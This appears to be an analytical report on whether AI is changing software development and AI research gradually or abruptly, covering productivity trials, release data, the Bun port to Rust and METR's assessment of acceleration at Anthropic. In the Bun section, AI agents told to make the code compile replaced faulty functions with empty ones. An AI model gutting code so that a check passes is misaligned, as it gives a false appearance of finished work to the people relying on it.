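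The growth row in the table below follows directly from the three views, and the other rows apply the same reasoning to software. Steady figures today can't rule out an abrupt break, because little may change before the last steps that need a human disappear.

| Observation | Karpathy: AGI blends in | Christiano's slow takeoff | Abrupt break |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Price of a finished task | Keeps falling at about the earlier rate | Falls faster and faster over several years | Falls by ten or more years' worth within a year |
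| Output shipped | Keeps rising steadily | Accelerates for several years | Multiplies within months |
| Human hours per product | Fall slowly, as people keep the hardest steps | Fall quickly, but over several years | Drop to almost nothing when the last human step disappears |
| Demand for programmers | Shifts gradually towards new tasks | Holds up while people are the bottleneck, then falls over several years | Holds up until the last human step disappears, then collapses |
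| Economic growth | Stays close to its earlier rate | World output doubles over four years before it first doubles in one | World output doubles in one year with no earlier four-year doubling |

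## Has AI changed software development gradually or suddenly?

Programmers who use AI now write far more code, but they release only somewhat more finished software, and total use of new apps has not increased. Most of this change looks gradual. The clearest exception is a project from May 2026, in which one engineer supervising a group of AI agents did in 11 days what he thinks would have taken a small team a year.

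### METR's two trials

In the first half of 2025, AI made one group of experienced programmers slower. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a METR trial with 16 developers, who had worked on their open-source projects for five years on average. Each of their 246 tasks was randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed. The developers had expected AI to cut the time by 24%, and afterwards they still thought it had saved them 20%.

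The slowdown finding is now out of date, because the developers mostly used Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet. Their misjudgement still matters, since many claims about AI and programming rest on guesses about how long the work would have taken without AI.

METR started a second trial in August 2025 with 57 developers, ten of whom had also taken part in the first. In February, METR (2026) estimated that AI cut task time by 18% among the returning developers and by 4% among the new ones. Neither result rules out a slowdown, because the intervals run from 38% less time to 9% more for the returning developers and from 15% less to 9% more for the new ones.

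METR doesn't trust these estimates, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30% to 50% of participants said they had kept some tasks out of the trial. One avoided submitting tasks that would take 2 hours with AI but 20 without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made people less willing to put up with the inconvenience.

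A trial can miss a large effect of AI if a few tasks are left out. Suppose a developer has ten tasks, and AI makes no difference to seven of them, which take 10 hours each. The other three take 20 hours each by hand and 2 hours each with AI. AI then cuts the total from 130 hours to 76, or 42%. If the developer keeps those three tasks out of the trial, METR will find that AI has no effect.

METR therefore thinks AI probably helped more than its figures suggest, but it can't tell how much more. The developers' reluctance to work without AI is a notable change in less than a year. It is better evidence that they like AI than that AI makes them faster, since the developers in the first trial liked it too.

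### A company that tried to double its output

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double their output, measured in pull requests, within a year. A pull request is a set of code changes that a programmer submits for review before it is merged into the main program. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026.

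The company reached that point in the tenth month. The average active developer submitted 44.3 pull requests in April 2026, 2.09 times the monthly average of 21.2 in early 2025. He et al. estimated how much of this increase came from AI by comparing each developer's output before and after they started using it, then subtracting the change among colleagues whose AI use stayed the same. Their main estimate is that AI made developers 1.46 times as productive by this measure.

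That figure is uncertain, because developers chose when to start using AI and how much to use it. The average gain was only 14% and 18% when estimated with two stricter methods, and either result could be due to chance. He and his colleagues think these methods understate an effect that grows with use.

The gain grew gradually. Output barely changed when the company announced the target. Developers submitted about 12% more pull requests when they started using AI, and the increase grew until they were submitting twice as many after nine months.

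He and colleagues also looked for jumps after Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, the last two of which many programmers had called a step change. As a check, they tested a made-up release in August 2025, when no new model came out, and it seemed to have as large an effect as the three real ones. The company's use of AI was rising so steeply that almost any date would have looked important.

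#### What happened to merging and reverts

The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, so the developers didn't raise their count of pull requests by splitting their work into smaller pieces. New features and bug fixes also made up more of the total. Longer hours explain at most a fifth of the increase. Most of the extra code went into the product and stayed there, since the share of pull requests that the company merged fell only from 91% to 85%, and the share that reverted, or undid, an earlier change fell slightly.

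Whether the code was as good as before is less certain, because the people who used to check it now check much less. The number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold and the number of reviewers only 1.5-fold. The company filled the gap with AI reviewers:

| Share of pull requests with | Before the target | April 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with written comments | 39% | 21% |
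| An automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

A steady merge rate is weaker evidence of code quality once reviewers have become more lenient. The revert rate is better evidence, since users complain about broken software no matter who approved it, but it misses faults that take a year to surface. Reviewers may be becoming more lenient elsewhere too. *On Autopilot?* (2026) finds that most pull requests written by a person with AI in open-source projects closed without explicit review.

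This company was also a nearly ideal setting for AI because it set no limit on spending on AI tools and had a lot of new code. AI raised output by 44% in projects started since 2022 but by only 12% in older ones, a gain that could be due to chance. METR's first trial also took place in mature projects, which may partly explain why its developers did so badly.

### From written code to released software

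Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, followed work past the merged pull request, which is not yet a product. They used data on more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, the largest site for sharing code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with one who had been equally active in the same week a year earlier, to avoid comparing adopters with people who might be using AI privately.

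They separated three generations of tools: autocomplete, which suggests the next few lines; agents that work alongside the developer; and agents that work on their own until they finish. A developer who adopted all three produced much more at every stage, but the increase shrank as the code got closer to users:

| Measure | Output compared with before AI |
| --- | --- |
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
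| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases (numbered versions for users) | 1.3 times |

Commits rose by 180%, but releases rose by only 30%. Autocomplete raised releases by about 10%, and agents that work alongside a developer raised them by another 20%. These gains compound to about 32%, so fully independent agents seem to have added almost nothing to releases, even though they added a lot of code.

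An earlier study found a similar gap with older tools. In *Who is using AI to code?*, Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues (2026) trained a program to recognise AI-written code and estimated that AI was writing 29% of new Python functions in the United States. They estimated that this increased people's code contributions by 3.6%.

#### Why so much code produces so few releases

Demirer and colleagues attribute the gap to the work people still do, such as reviewing changes and preparing a release. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI's output and human effort. This measures how easily one can replace the other, and zero would mean that neither can replace the other at all.

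An elasticity of 0.25 is very restrictive. Suppose that code (C) and human effort (H) matter equally at one stage of a project, and that both start at 1. The output of that stage is then:

(½ × C⁻³ + ½ × H⁻³)^(−1/3)

If people do the same amount of work as before, doubling the code raises output by 21%. Ten times as much code raises it by 26%, and no amount could raise it further. This is a version of the bottleneck that limits how much a whole project speeds up when AI speeds up only the coding.

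The gap between coding activity and releases implies that writing code was never most of the work of making software, so measures of coding activity greatly overstate AI's effect on the software people receive. Releases might rise quickly if AI could also review and release code.

The 30% figure may be too low, because new projects take time to reach a release and the data leave out most software that companies write for internal use. It may be too high if developers tend to adopt AI tools just as they start something ambitious, since matching on past activity can't fully correct for that. The figure also counts all releases equally, even though they differ in size.

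#### Do people use the extra software?

Demirer and colleagues also counted new apps in four marketplaces. Since mid-2025 the number has accelerated sharply in the Apple App Store and the Chrome Web Store and risen more mildly on Google Play. It has hardly changed on SourceForge, an older site for downloading programs.

Total use of new apps in their first three months, measured by ratings or downloads, didn't rise in any of the four. A growing share of the new apps reached almost nobody. Many of them may be poor, or good ones may be harder to find among so many. An app made for three friends could also be worthwhile without appearing in these figures, but if all the extra apps were like that, it would be hard to call the change an industrial revolution.

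### The port of Bun

The best case for a sudden change is Jarred Sumner's translation of Bun, a widely used program for running JavaScript, from the programming language Zig to Rust. Bun consisted of 535,496 lines of Zig, which requires programmers to manage memory by hand, and small mistakes kept causing crashes and memory leaks. Rust catches many of those mistakes before the program runs.

Sumner (2026), in *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, describes how he used about 64 copies of Claude at a time, running an early version of Claude Fable 5:

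1. He spent three hours working out rules with Claude for translating Zig into Rust, then tried them on three files.
2. The agents translated all 1,448 files. One copy of Claude wrote each translation, and two others looked for mistakes in it.
3. They fixed around 16,000 errors that stopped the new code from compiling.
4. They ran Bun's existing tests and fixed whatever failed, until every test passed on all six types of computer that Bun supports.

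Sumner read the agents' output for most of the 11 days and stepped in when they went wrong. At one point they were undoing each other's work. Later, when he told them to get the code to compile, they replaced some of the faulty functions with empty ones. Each time he changed the instructions instead of repairing the code himself.

#### What it would have cost before

Sumner thinks three engineers who knew the code well would have needed about a year to do the port by hand. If an engineer costs $250,000 a year, that would have cost $750,000. Running Claude cost around $165,000 at Anthropic's list prices. With two weeks of Sumner's salary included, using the agents was about 77% cheaper. If software had been getting 30% cheaper every year, that would be about four years of progress at once.

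The saving in human time is much larger. Three years of work became 11 days, a fall of 99%, which equals almost 13 years of progress at the same rate. By AI Impacts' standard this is a moderate jump, while the fall in price isn't one. They differ because Sumner replaced expensive human time with machine time that still cost $165,000.

Both calculations depend on an estimate by Sumner, who is an interested party because he works at Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025. METR's first trial also gives reason to doubt programmers' estimates of how much time AI has saved them. The human-time figure is especially uncertain because the work continued after Sumner merged the new code. If tidying up took him another two months, the jump would shrink to less than eight years.

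Even in this port, writing the code was the quickest stage. According to The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*, the agents wrote the first draft in about two days. None of it worked, and they needed roughly nine more days to pass the tests. On 19 July, more than nine weeks after the tests passed, Willison (2026) noted that the latest stable version of Bun still predated the port.

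#### How well the port has held up

The port has held up well so far. Sumner counted 19 regressions, things that used to work and then broke, and said in July that his team had fixed them all. Claude Code has run on the new version since June. Willison found an unreleased version of Bun in his own copy of Claude Code, which supports this.

Prisma, which makes database software, provides evidence from outside Anthropic. It ran both versions through a test that had repeatedly exposed a memory leak. The old version's memory use passed 900 megabytes after about 96 rounds, while the new version's stayed at or below roughly 118 megabytes through 4,096 rounds. The new version also recovered from a fault that had reliably frozen the old one.

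The Bun team has since released the port as version 1.4, and reports that one test website used 1,303 megabytes of memory under the last Zig version and 222 under 1.4. These are the project's own tests, and other improvements may explain some of the difference. Nobody can know yet whether the new code will be harder to maintain over several years, though Sumner says that it closely resembles the old code and that his team finds it familiar.

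#### Why this was a favourable case

Few programming jobs come with such exact instructions. The old program already defined what the new one should do, so nobody had to find out what users wanted or choose between designs. Bun also had over a million automated checks written in a third language, TypeScript, so the agents could run them unchanged on the Rust version. Shopify's Liquid, which an agent made 53% faster, also had a good set of tests.

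The tests were very good but incomplete. All of them passed before Sumner merged the code, but the 19 regressions got through. Most came from lines that looked the same in both languages but behaved differently. An agent working on a program with only a few tests could make hundreds of such mistakes without warning.

Sumner was also an unusual supervisor. He wrote the first version of Bun himself, and began it by translating someone else's program line by line. Willison calls the port "an extremely sophisticated piece of agentic engineering", which credits Sumner as much as Claude. A company that gave the same agents to an average team might get a much worse result.

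The port was still significant, even though it was a translation. Sumner didn't expect it to work when he started, and says that until recently a project like Bun could never change its language once it had chosen one. For at least one large program, a choice that had been practically permanent could now be reversed in under two weeks.

### Price per token and price per finished task

The price of AI seems to be falling fast or rising, depending on what one buys. Companies charge by the token, which is a word or piece of a word. Ben Cottier and colleagues at Epoch AI earlier estimated that the token price of a given level of performance might be falling between 10-fold and 1,000-fold a year. But newer models often use many more tokens to answer the same question, so a lower token price doesn't guarantee that an answer will cost less.

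Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, allowed for this by estimating what it cost to run a whole benchmark at a given level of performance. They used prices from April 2024 to November 2025 and looked at the models that offered the best value:

| Benchmark | Fall in price each year | 90% interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPQA-Diamond (difficult science questions) | 5.3-fold | 2.4 to 11.5 |
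| A mock version of AIME (competition mathematics) | 11.7-fold | 5.3 to 25.9 |
| SWE-bench Verified (problems in real software) | 4.7-fold | 0.7 to 32.2 |

The first two falls are clearly real. The third matters most for software but rests on only 13 data points. A factor below 1 means a rise, so the price of solving these software problems could have risen by almost half or fallen 32-fold each year.

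Gundlach and colleagues also found that the cost of running the best available model rose 3- to 18-fold a year. This is compatible with last year's level of ability getting cheaper. If each token becomes 10 times cheaper but a slightly better answer takes 100 times as many tokens, the better answer costs 10 times as much.

*The Price of Intelligence* (2026) tried to extend the record to July 2026 by multiplying each model's price by the number of tokens it used on a fixed set of tests. All 12 of its estimates, whether of the change in price per task or of how far that change differed from a simpler measure, are compatible with zero. The main difficulty was that about two-thirds of the data combined earlier prices with token counts measured later, so the method couldn't have detected whether a model had become more or less wordy over its lifetime.

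#### Why dearer AI can still make software cheaper

At the company that He and colleagues studied, spending on Claude Code rose from $42 per developer a month in July 2025 to $856 in April 2026. Pull requests per developer rose only about 1.7-fold, so the company's spending on Claude Code per pull request rose more than tenfold.

The AI probably still saved money, because programmers cost so much more. If a programmer costs $15,000 a month and completes 21.2 pull requests, each pull request costs about $708. With $856 of AI and 44.3 pull requests, each costs $358, or 49% less. With costs falling 30% a year, the assumed trend, that drop would take nearly two years. It took a little over one, which is faster than the trend but not by enough to call it a leap.

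The saving shrinks again when measured per release. If the same extra spending on AI produced only 30% more releases, as in Demirer and colleagues' data, the cost of each release would fall by 19%. This estimate is rough because it combines two different groups of programmers, but it shows how easily a very large fall in the price of AI can lead to only a modest fall in the price of software.

### Programmers' jobs

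A rapid fall in demand for programmers would be much easier to notice than a change in the cost of producing a release. These studies measure output, not employment, so they give only indirect evidence about demand, and that evidence doesn't point to mass replacement.

At the company He and colleagues studied, total pull requests grew 3.1-fold and pull requests per active developer grew 2.09-fold, which implies about 1.5 times as many active developers by the end. Some of the additional developers may have been managers who returned to programming, since managers had the largest gains from AI. Even so, the company did not halve its number of developers when average output per developer doubled.

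The gains were also similar for junior and senior engineers. This is weak evidence against the fear that AI makes only senior people worth employing. But the study compares people who already had jobs, and a company could help its junior engineers work faster while hiring fewer new ones.

Sumner says his team would never have spent a year on the port by hand, so it probably didn't replace three jobs. The realistic alternative was to keep fixing the old version's bugs. As with Eli Tyre's 70-hour software project, AI made something that nobody would have paid for at the earlier price.

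National figures on programmers' employment would be a more direct test, but hard to interpret. Companies also hire less when interest rates rise, and some may cut jobs because they expect AI to do work it can't yet do. Steady employment wouldn't rule out a sudden change later.

### Which results suggest a break?

Each result fits some explanations of the change better than others:

| Result | What it fits best | Reason |
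| --- | --- | --- |
| Twice as many pull requests at one company | A gradual fall in costs | The gain built up over about nine months of use |
| 30% more releases | A gradual fall in costs | It is a small gain from three generations of tools |
| No rise in the use of new apps | A gradual fall in costs, or no effect yet | A break in production hasn't reached users |
| More new apps since mid-2025 | A break, probably a kink | The number accelerated in two large marketplaces |
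| The port of Bun | A break, in porting | Human time may have fallen by more than ten years' worth |
| METR's second trial | Either | Developers withheld the tasks on which AI might help most |
| The price of a finished task | Either | The estimates for software allow both a rise and a large fall |
| Programmers' jobs | Either | Demand could hold up until just before a break |

The evidence against a jump across all software is fairly good, because a jump in useful output should have shown up in releases or app use, and it hasn't. It is harder to rule out that growth has sped up, because developers' output has risen with each generation of tools and most of the data end in spring 2026, before Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra came out.

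The port of Bun is only one project. A few more large ports by ordinary teams would show whether Sumner's result was exceptional. It would be even more impressive if agents could build a large program with no earlier version or ready-made tests, and people chose to use it.

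## Is AI speeding up AI research, and could that be the discontinuity?

AI is probably speeding up AI research at the leading companies, and this is the best candidate for a real threshold. A better model helps researchers build the next one, which may then help them even more. The threshold would be the point where each improvement starts leading to a larger one rather than a smaller one. Most other proposed lines between today's AI and AGI depend on someone's choice of tasks or pass mark, but this one does not. Engineers could cross it through a series of unremarkable improvements.

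### How smooth progress can cross a sharp line

Suppose that one round of improvements to an AI model lets researchers make another round *f* times as large, and that every later round does the same. If the first round counts as 1, the total is:

1 + f + f² + f³ + …

With f = 0.5, the rounds are 1, 0.5, 0.25 and so on, and the total never exceeds 2. With f = 1.1, each round is larger than the last, and the total is about 16 after ten rounds and about 1,160 after fifty. The total approaches 1/(1 − f) for any f below 1 and grows without limit if f is 1 or more.

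Even if f rises smoothly, the eventual total changes abruptly as f reaches 1. Raising f from 0.5 to 0.6 lifts the total from 2 to 2.5, while raising it from 0.9 to 1 lifts the total from 10 to infinity. In reality something would stop the growth, such as a shortage of chips or electricity, but the total might by then be far above where it started.

People might not notice when f passed 1, because the difference becomes obvious only much later. Five rounds add up to 4.5 with f = 0.95 and 5.5 with f = 1.05, while fifty rounds add up to 18 and 209 respectively.

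### The condition in a fuller model

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, replace f with quantities that AI companies could measure. They start from algorithmic efficiency. If researchers find a way to train an equally good model with half the computing power, algorithmic efficiency has doubled. Three numbers then determine how strong the feedback is:

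- *a* is the percentage by which new improvements speed up when efficiency is already 1% higher. It is low if researchers have used up the easy ideas.
- *r* is the percentage by which new improvements speed up when AI is 1% more capable.
- *c* is the percentage by which AI becomes more capable when efficiency is 1% higher.

Progress accelerates without any extra researchers or chips if:

a + (r × c) > 1

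Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a is 0.4 and c is 0.5. If r is 0.8, the sum is 0.8, and progress will slow down unless the company keeps adding people or computing power. If better models raise r to 1.4, the sum is 1.1 and progress speeds up by itself, which Cunningham and colleagues call self-sustaining acceleration.

Unlike in the simple model, progress continues when the sum is below 1, but it keeps slowing. If the sum is 0.5, each doubling of efficiency takes about 1.4 times as long as the one before. If the sum is 1.5, each takes only about 0.7 times as long, so an endless series of doublings would fit into about 3.4 years if the first took one year. That is impossible, but it fits economists' definition of an intelligence explosion as capabilities reaching infinity in a finite time.

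Other technologies offer little reason to expect this. In industries from farming to semiconductors, a is well below 1, so steady progress has needed more and more researchers. The new element in AI is r × c, AI's contribution to its own development.

#### Why full automation might not be enough

The mathematician I. J. Good wrote in 1965 that a machine far more intelligent than people could design even better machines, and that an "intelligence explosion" would unquestionably follow. Cunningham and colleagues disagree that this is certain. They argue that even if AI did all the research, the sum could stay below 1 because new ideas are getting harder to find.

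AI progress could also be limited by whatever AI can't improve, just as a software project is limited by its other tasks when AI speeds up only the coding. If AI could reduce only one half of the computation used in training, even eliminating that half would make training only twice as efficient. Progress would accelerate for a while and then stall, a pattern Cunningham and colleagues call a growth spurt. They expect larger gains where results are easy to check, such as making a finished model run faster, than in choosing the basic design of a network.

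A feedback loop could also speed up AI research but have little effect elsewhere. The skills that improve training code may be quite different from those that most employers pay for, so algorithms might improve quickly while economic growth hardly changed. This would be a discontinuity in AI research, but not yet a transformation of the economy.

#### How strong the loop seems to be

Cunningham and colleagues measure capabilities with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. They calculate that acceleration would sustain itself if each extra point on the index made AI research at least 15% more productive. They roughly estimate that each point has added about 9% since coding agents appeared, which is about 60% of that threshold.

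The 9% figure is based on engineers' own estimates of how much AI helps them, and in METR's first trial, developers thought AI had saved them time when it had slowed them down. Cunningham, who works at METR, and his colleagues call the 9% figure a back-of-the-envelope calculation. They also see evidence that it has been rising, so they don't rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

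### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The most detailed evidence outsiders have gathered inside an AI company comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's reviewers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, from 12 August to 29 October, working the equivalent of about two and a half full-time employees. They interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. According to Mowshowitz, the more sensitive material included records of algorithmic efficiency, the scores of unreleased models and notes on which employees were behind which advances.

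METR took no money from Anthropic but accepted free use of its models. One member of the team had turned down a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed that person's work.

#### How much progress sped up

METR measured progress with AECI, Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index. It found that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, so Anthropic had made about two years' worth of earlier progress in one year. The result depends on how METR does the calculation:

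| Estimate | Speed compared with the earlier rate |
| --- | --- |
| METR's main calculation | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other reasonable ways of doing the analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times, but 1.3 or 3 wouldn't surprise it |

At 1.1, hardly anything would have changed. The main figure is also higher than the 1.7 Anthropic published with its Haiku 5.5 model. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR included newer models that Anthropic hadn't released. Three of these finished training between July and October, according to *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* in The Indian Express. The strongest evidence of acceleration therefore comes from unreleased models, which outsiders can't test.

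Bot Mutiny gives two possible explanations for the 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make its recent progress look faster than it was. Or other companies may tune their models more closely to benchmarks, which would make Anthropic's progress look slower in comparison. The first explanation would cast doubt on the main estimate, while the second would suggest that the 1.4 itself is misleading.

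The choice of index matters too. AECI covers tasks whose answers are easy to check, and Anthropic's models are nearing the maximum score on more and more of its benchmarks. METR doesn't claim that Anthropic's models are improving twice as fast at everything.

#### How much of it AI caused

METR guesses that AI is responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration, but stresses that the number is very uncertain. It thinks other causes probably played a large part in late 2025. If the 80% refers to the extra progress, AI accounts for about 0.7 of the additional 0.9, and other causes for about 0.2. Without AI's contribution, Anthropic would be moving at roughly 1.2 times its earlier rate, so AI would be speeding up its progress by a factor of about 1.6.

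Anthropic's employees report far larger effects. According to The Indian Express, those using the company's best internal model said in informal Slack polls that they were, on average, around 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. That is twice the figure they gave a few months earlier for Claude Mythos 5. Infobae reports that METR treated the polls as very weak evidence because people answered with little thought and because an individual's productivity is not the same as the company's.

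AI mostly helps Anthropic's researchers and doesn't yet replace them. METR reports that AI can't make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training on its own, though researchers told METR of "signs of life". METR also found no bottlenecks, such as a shortage of data or chips for experiments, that seemed likely to hold back further progress in the next 12 months. But its view of these bottlenecks changed several times as it saw more data, and it isn't confident in its current view.

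Mowshowitz was mainly surprised that others were surprised. METR's team hadn't expected a substantial acceleration, and the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. This makes the result slightly more credible, since METR wasn't trying to confirm something it already believed.

#### What Anthropic redacted

Anthropic could remove any non-public information from METR's report, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could say only that redactions existed and whether its conclusions depended on them. The redactions include estimates of algorithmic progress, which is one of the quantities Cunningham and colleagues most want companies to publish, and details of possible bottlenecks. Without this information, outsiders can't work out how strong the feedback loop between AI and AI research is.

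Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who oversees its policy on dangerous capabilities, defended the decision. In a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. But he says a full account would be commercially sensitive and might show other companies how to go faster, which would increase the risks that METR is worried about.

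That is a serious reason, but also a convenient one for a company that was about to sell shares to the public. It doesn't explain why nobody outside Anthropic and METR should see the evidence. Mowshowitz wants Congress to demand the full report, which a committee could presumably read without publishing.

Midway through the assessment, Anthropic also dropped METR's planned check of how the company divided its computing power between safety work and making models more capable, and METR never reached a conclusion.

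#### What a doubled rate says about the loop

A company's progress can double even if its feedback loop is far below the line. Suppose that people's own work adds 1 unit of progress every year, and that each unit made last year allows f further units this year. Progress in each year would then be:

| Year | f = 0.5 | f = 1 | f = 1.1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 2 | 2.1 |
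| 3 | 1.75 | 3 | 3.3 |
| 5 | 1.94 | 5 | 6.1 |
| 10 | 2.0 | 10 | 15.9 |

With f = 0.5, AI doubles the pace of progress, which then stays at that level, whereas with f = 1.1 the pace also roughly doubles at first but keeps rising. METR's estimate of 1.9 could describe a late year in the first column or an early year in the last, so one doubling isn't enough to distinguish the two cases.

### Anthropic's early-warning threshold

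Anthropic has an early-warning threshold for automated research, meant to show when AI might be speeding up AI development dangerously. In a companion report, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had on 15 July were low, but thinks those models had plausibly already crossed the threshold.

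Naam, in *The Real World vs the Graphs*, describes the threshold as the point at which AI doubles Anthropic's pace of progress. Anthropic said publicly in its August risk report that AI had made its research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast, as Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) also reported.

The private version was less definite. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that its central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but called it "plausible" that the true figure was above two. METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's main indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

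METR is right about this. Its own 95% interval for the acceleration, 1.5 to 2.8, is more than 40 times as wide as the gap between 1.97 and 2, and nobody can measure the pace of research precisely enough to tell those two numbers apart. The line is also meant to give early warning, and a company that waits until its best estimate is clearly above it may have crossed it months earlier.

"Twice as fast" can also refer to several things. METR's figure of 1.9 is the total acceleration in benchmark scores, whatever the cause. METR tentatively guesses that the figure would be about 1.6 if only AI's contribution counted. If the speed of researchers' own work counts, the Slack polls would put Anthropic far above two. Anyone who sets a threshold of "twice as fast" needs to specify what must be twice as fast, compared with when, and who has to be convinced.

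Anthropic officially makes that judgement itself, even though its plans depend on the result. Outside reviewers can disagree in public, as METR did. Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, went further than its review. In a comment that Mowshowitz quotes, she said that, based on METR's report and Anthropic's policy, the "dramatic acceleration" threshold seemed to have been crossed already. McCandlish promised that Anthropic would soon publish its own analysis of where it stands.

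The reviews have at least led to better evidence. In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February risk report didn't adequately support its conclusion. The report relied partly on a staff survey, which METR thought showed little because the sample was small and people are bad at answering such questions. METR also criticized Anthropic for overlooking the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before automating it completely. Six months later, the argument was about that possibility, and METR had internal data to examine instead of a survey.

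### OpenAI's data and Naam's critique

OpenAI has published more about how its agents perform on real research tasks. In September it announced that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that can do well-defined research tasks that take a skilled researcher a few days. People still direct the work and set the priorities. OpenAI chose the goal, defined it and decided that it had met it, so the announcement is only as credible as the data supporting it.

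Those data are less impressive than the title suggests. A person had to step in on more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that OpenAI's agents completed successfully. In the November update, agents finished 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks without help. An intern who needed help that often could still be useful, especially if they were fast and cheap, but nobody would leave them in charge of a project.

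Ramez Naam uses the same data to argue that the best-known charts of AI progress, which show METR's time horizon, are badly misleading. The time horizon is the length of task an AI can complete at a given success rate. Among the models METR has tested, the 80% time horizon has doubled with about every five extra points on the Epoch index, so forecasters can estimate newer models' time horizons from their index scores.

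Naam compares such estimates with what happens inside the companies. He finds that AI can do tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI with an 80% success rate. He has already raised the OpenAI figure to allow for ambiguous instructions, impossible tasks and faulty tools. The forecasts were roughly six hours for Google and nine hours for OpenAI, which are 41 and 33 times as long as he finds.

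#### How much of the gap is a difference in measurement

Part of the gap was predictable. METR times tasks by how long they take a generally skilled programmer, and an expert in the field can be up to ten times faster. Naam acknowledges this and points out that his gaps are larger than tenfold. But if the full factor of ten applies, the remaining gap is only about three- or fourfold. At the 89-day doubling time that METR measured in January, AI would close that gap in five or six months. Such a modest delay would hardly show that the forecast was fundamentally wrong.

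The slow growth in task length that Naam finds at OpenAI between June and October is a better argument. A fixed difference between experts and other programmers would make every task look shorter, but it wouldn't slow the trend. If real tasks are getting longer much more slowly than benchmark tasks, the gap between them will keep widening.

Still, four months is a short period, and the tasks may have changed during it. Researchers are likely to give a better agent vaguer and more difficult work, so its success rate could stay flat even as it became much more useful. Naam's correction for ambiguous tasks addresses how difficult the tasks were more than whether their difficulty changed. Researchers could settle whether the agents had improved by giving each new model the same sample of real tasks from, say, January.

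#### Can Naam and METR both be right?

METR's finding doesn't contradict Naam's argument, because METR's is about well-specified tasks and Naam's is about messy ones. METR also accepts that benchmarks leave out much of this messiness, and Naam credits METR with working to improve them.

But Naam's evidence matters a great deal for the feedback loop, because the tasks he discusses are AI research. Anthropic's index could rise twice as fast without strengthening the loop if each point did less to help researchers. Suppose a model gains 10 points in a year and each point makes research 9% more productive. Productivity then rises about 2.4-fold. If the model gains 20 points but each adds only 4%, productivity rises about 2.2-fold, so benchmark scores alone can't show which gain helps research more.

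AI with a 16-minute time horizon could still speed up research a lot, because a researcher's day contains many short tasks, and a person can check the agent's work and try again after a failure. Most of what METR found at Anthropic was this kind of help, which is quite different from an AI running a project alone.

### Could spending explain the acceleration?

AI companies have been spending more every year, and that alone might explain their faster progress. According to Naam, the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration. He adds that their analysis leaves open how much of the gain came from AI.

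METR is confident that Anthropic's acceleration did not come from faster growth in training compute. This does not necessarily contradict Imas and Garicano, because training compute is only one of the things that money buys. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that in 2024 OpenAI used only 10% of its research compute on the final training of its models, and the rest on experiments and other training that never directly became a product. They also cite estimates that the leading companies' staff has been growing two- to threefold a year. Anthropic could therefore have hired many more people and run many more experiments without scaling up its main training runs any faster than before.

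Spending is hard to separate from AI's help with research, because each leads to the other. Better models bring in more customers, whose money pays for more chips and researchers. Cunningham and colleagues include this loop in their fuller model and think it is obviously already operating inside AI companies. If Anthropic used income from Claude to buy more computing power, then AI caused some of the acceleration by raising revenue rather than by helping with research.

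A loop that works mainly through spending is much less likely to cause a sudden break than one that works through better research ideas, although it could still change a great deal over a decade. Money takes time to turn into progress because someone has to build the data centres and generate the electricity, while better ideas can go straight into the next training run.

### Is there a kink?

Anthropic's internal scores probably show a kink, a lasting change in the rate of progress. The 95% interval for METR's main estimate starts at 1.5, well above 1, and the recent models come from several separate training runs. However, METR chose among several reasonable methods, and one of them gives only 1.1.

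It is less clear that the whole industry has sped up in the past year. Anthropic was behind its competitors for part of the earlier period, and Naam thinks much of its public acceleration was catching up. A company catching up can copy some of what others have discovered, which is generally easier than discovering it. GPT-6 Astra was at most slightly ahead of the trend on Epoch's index.

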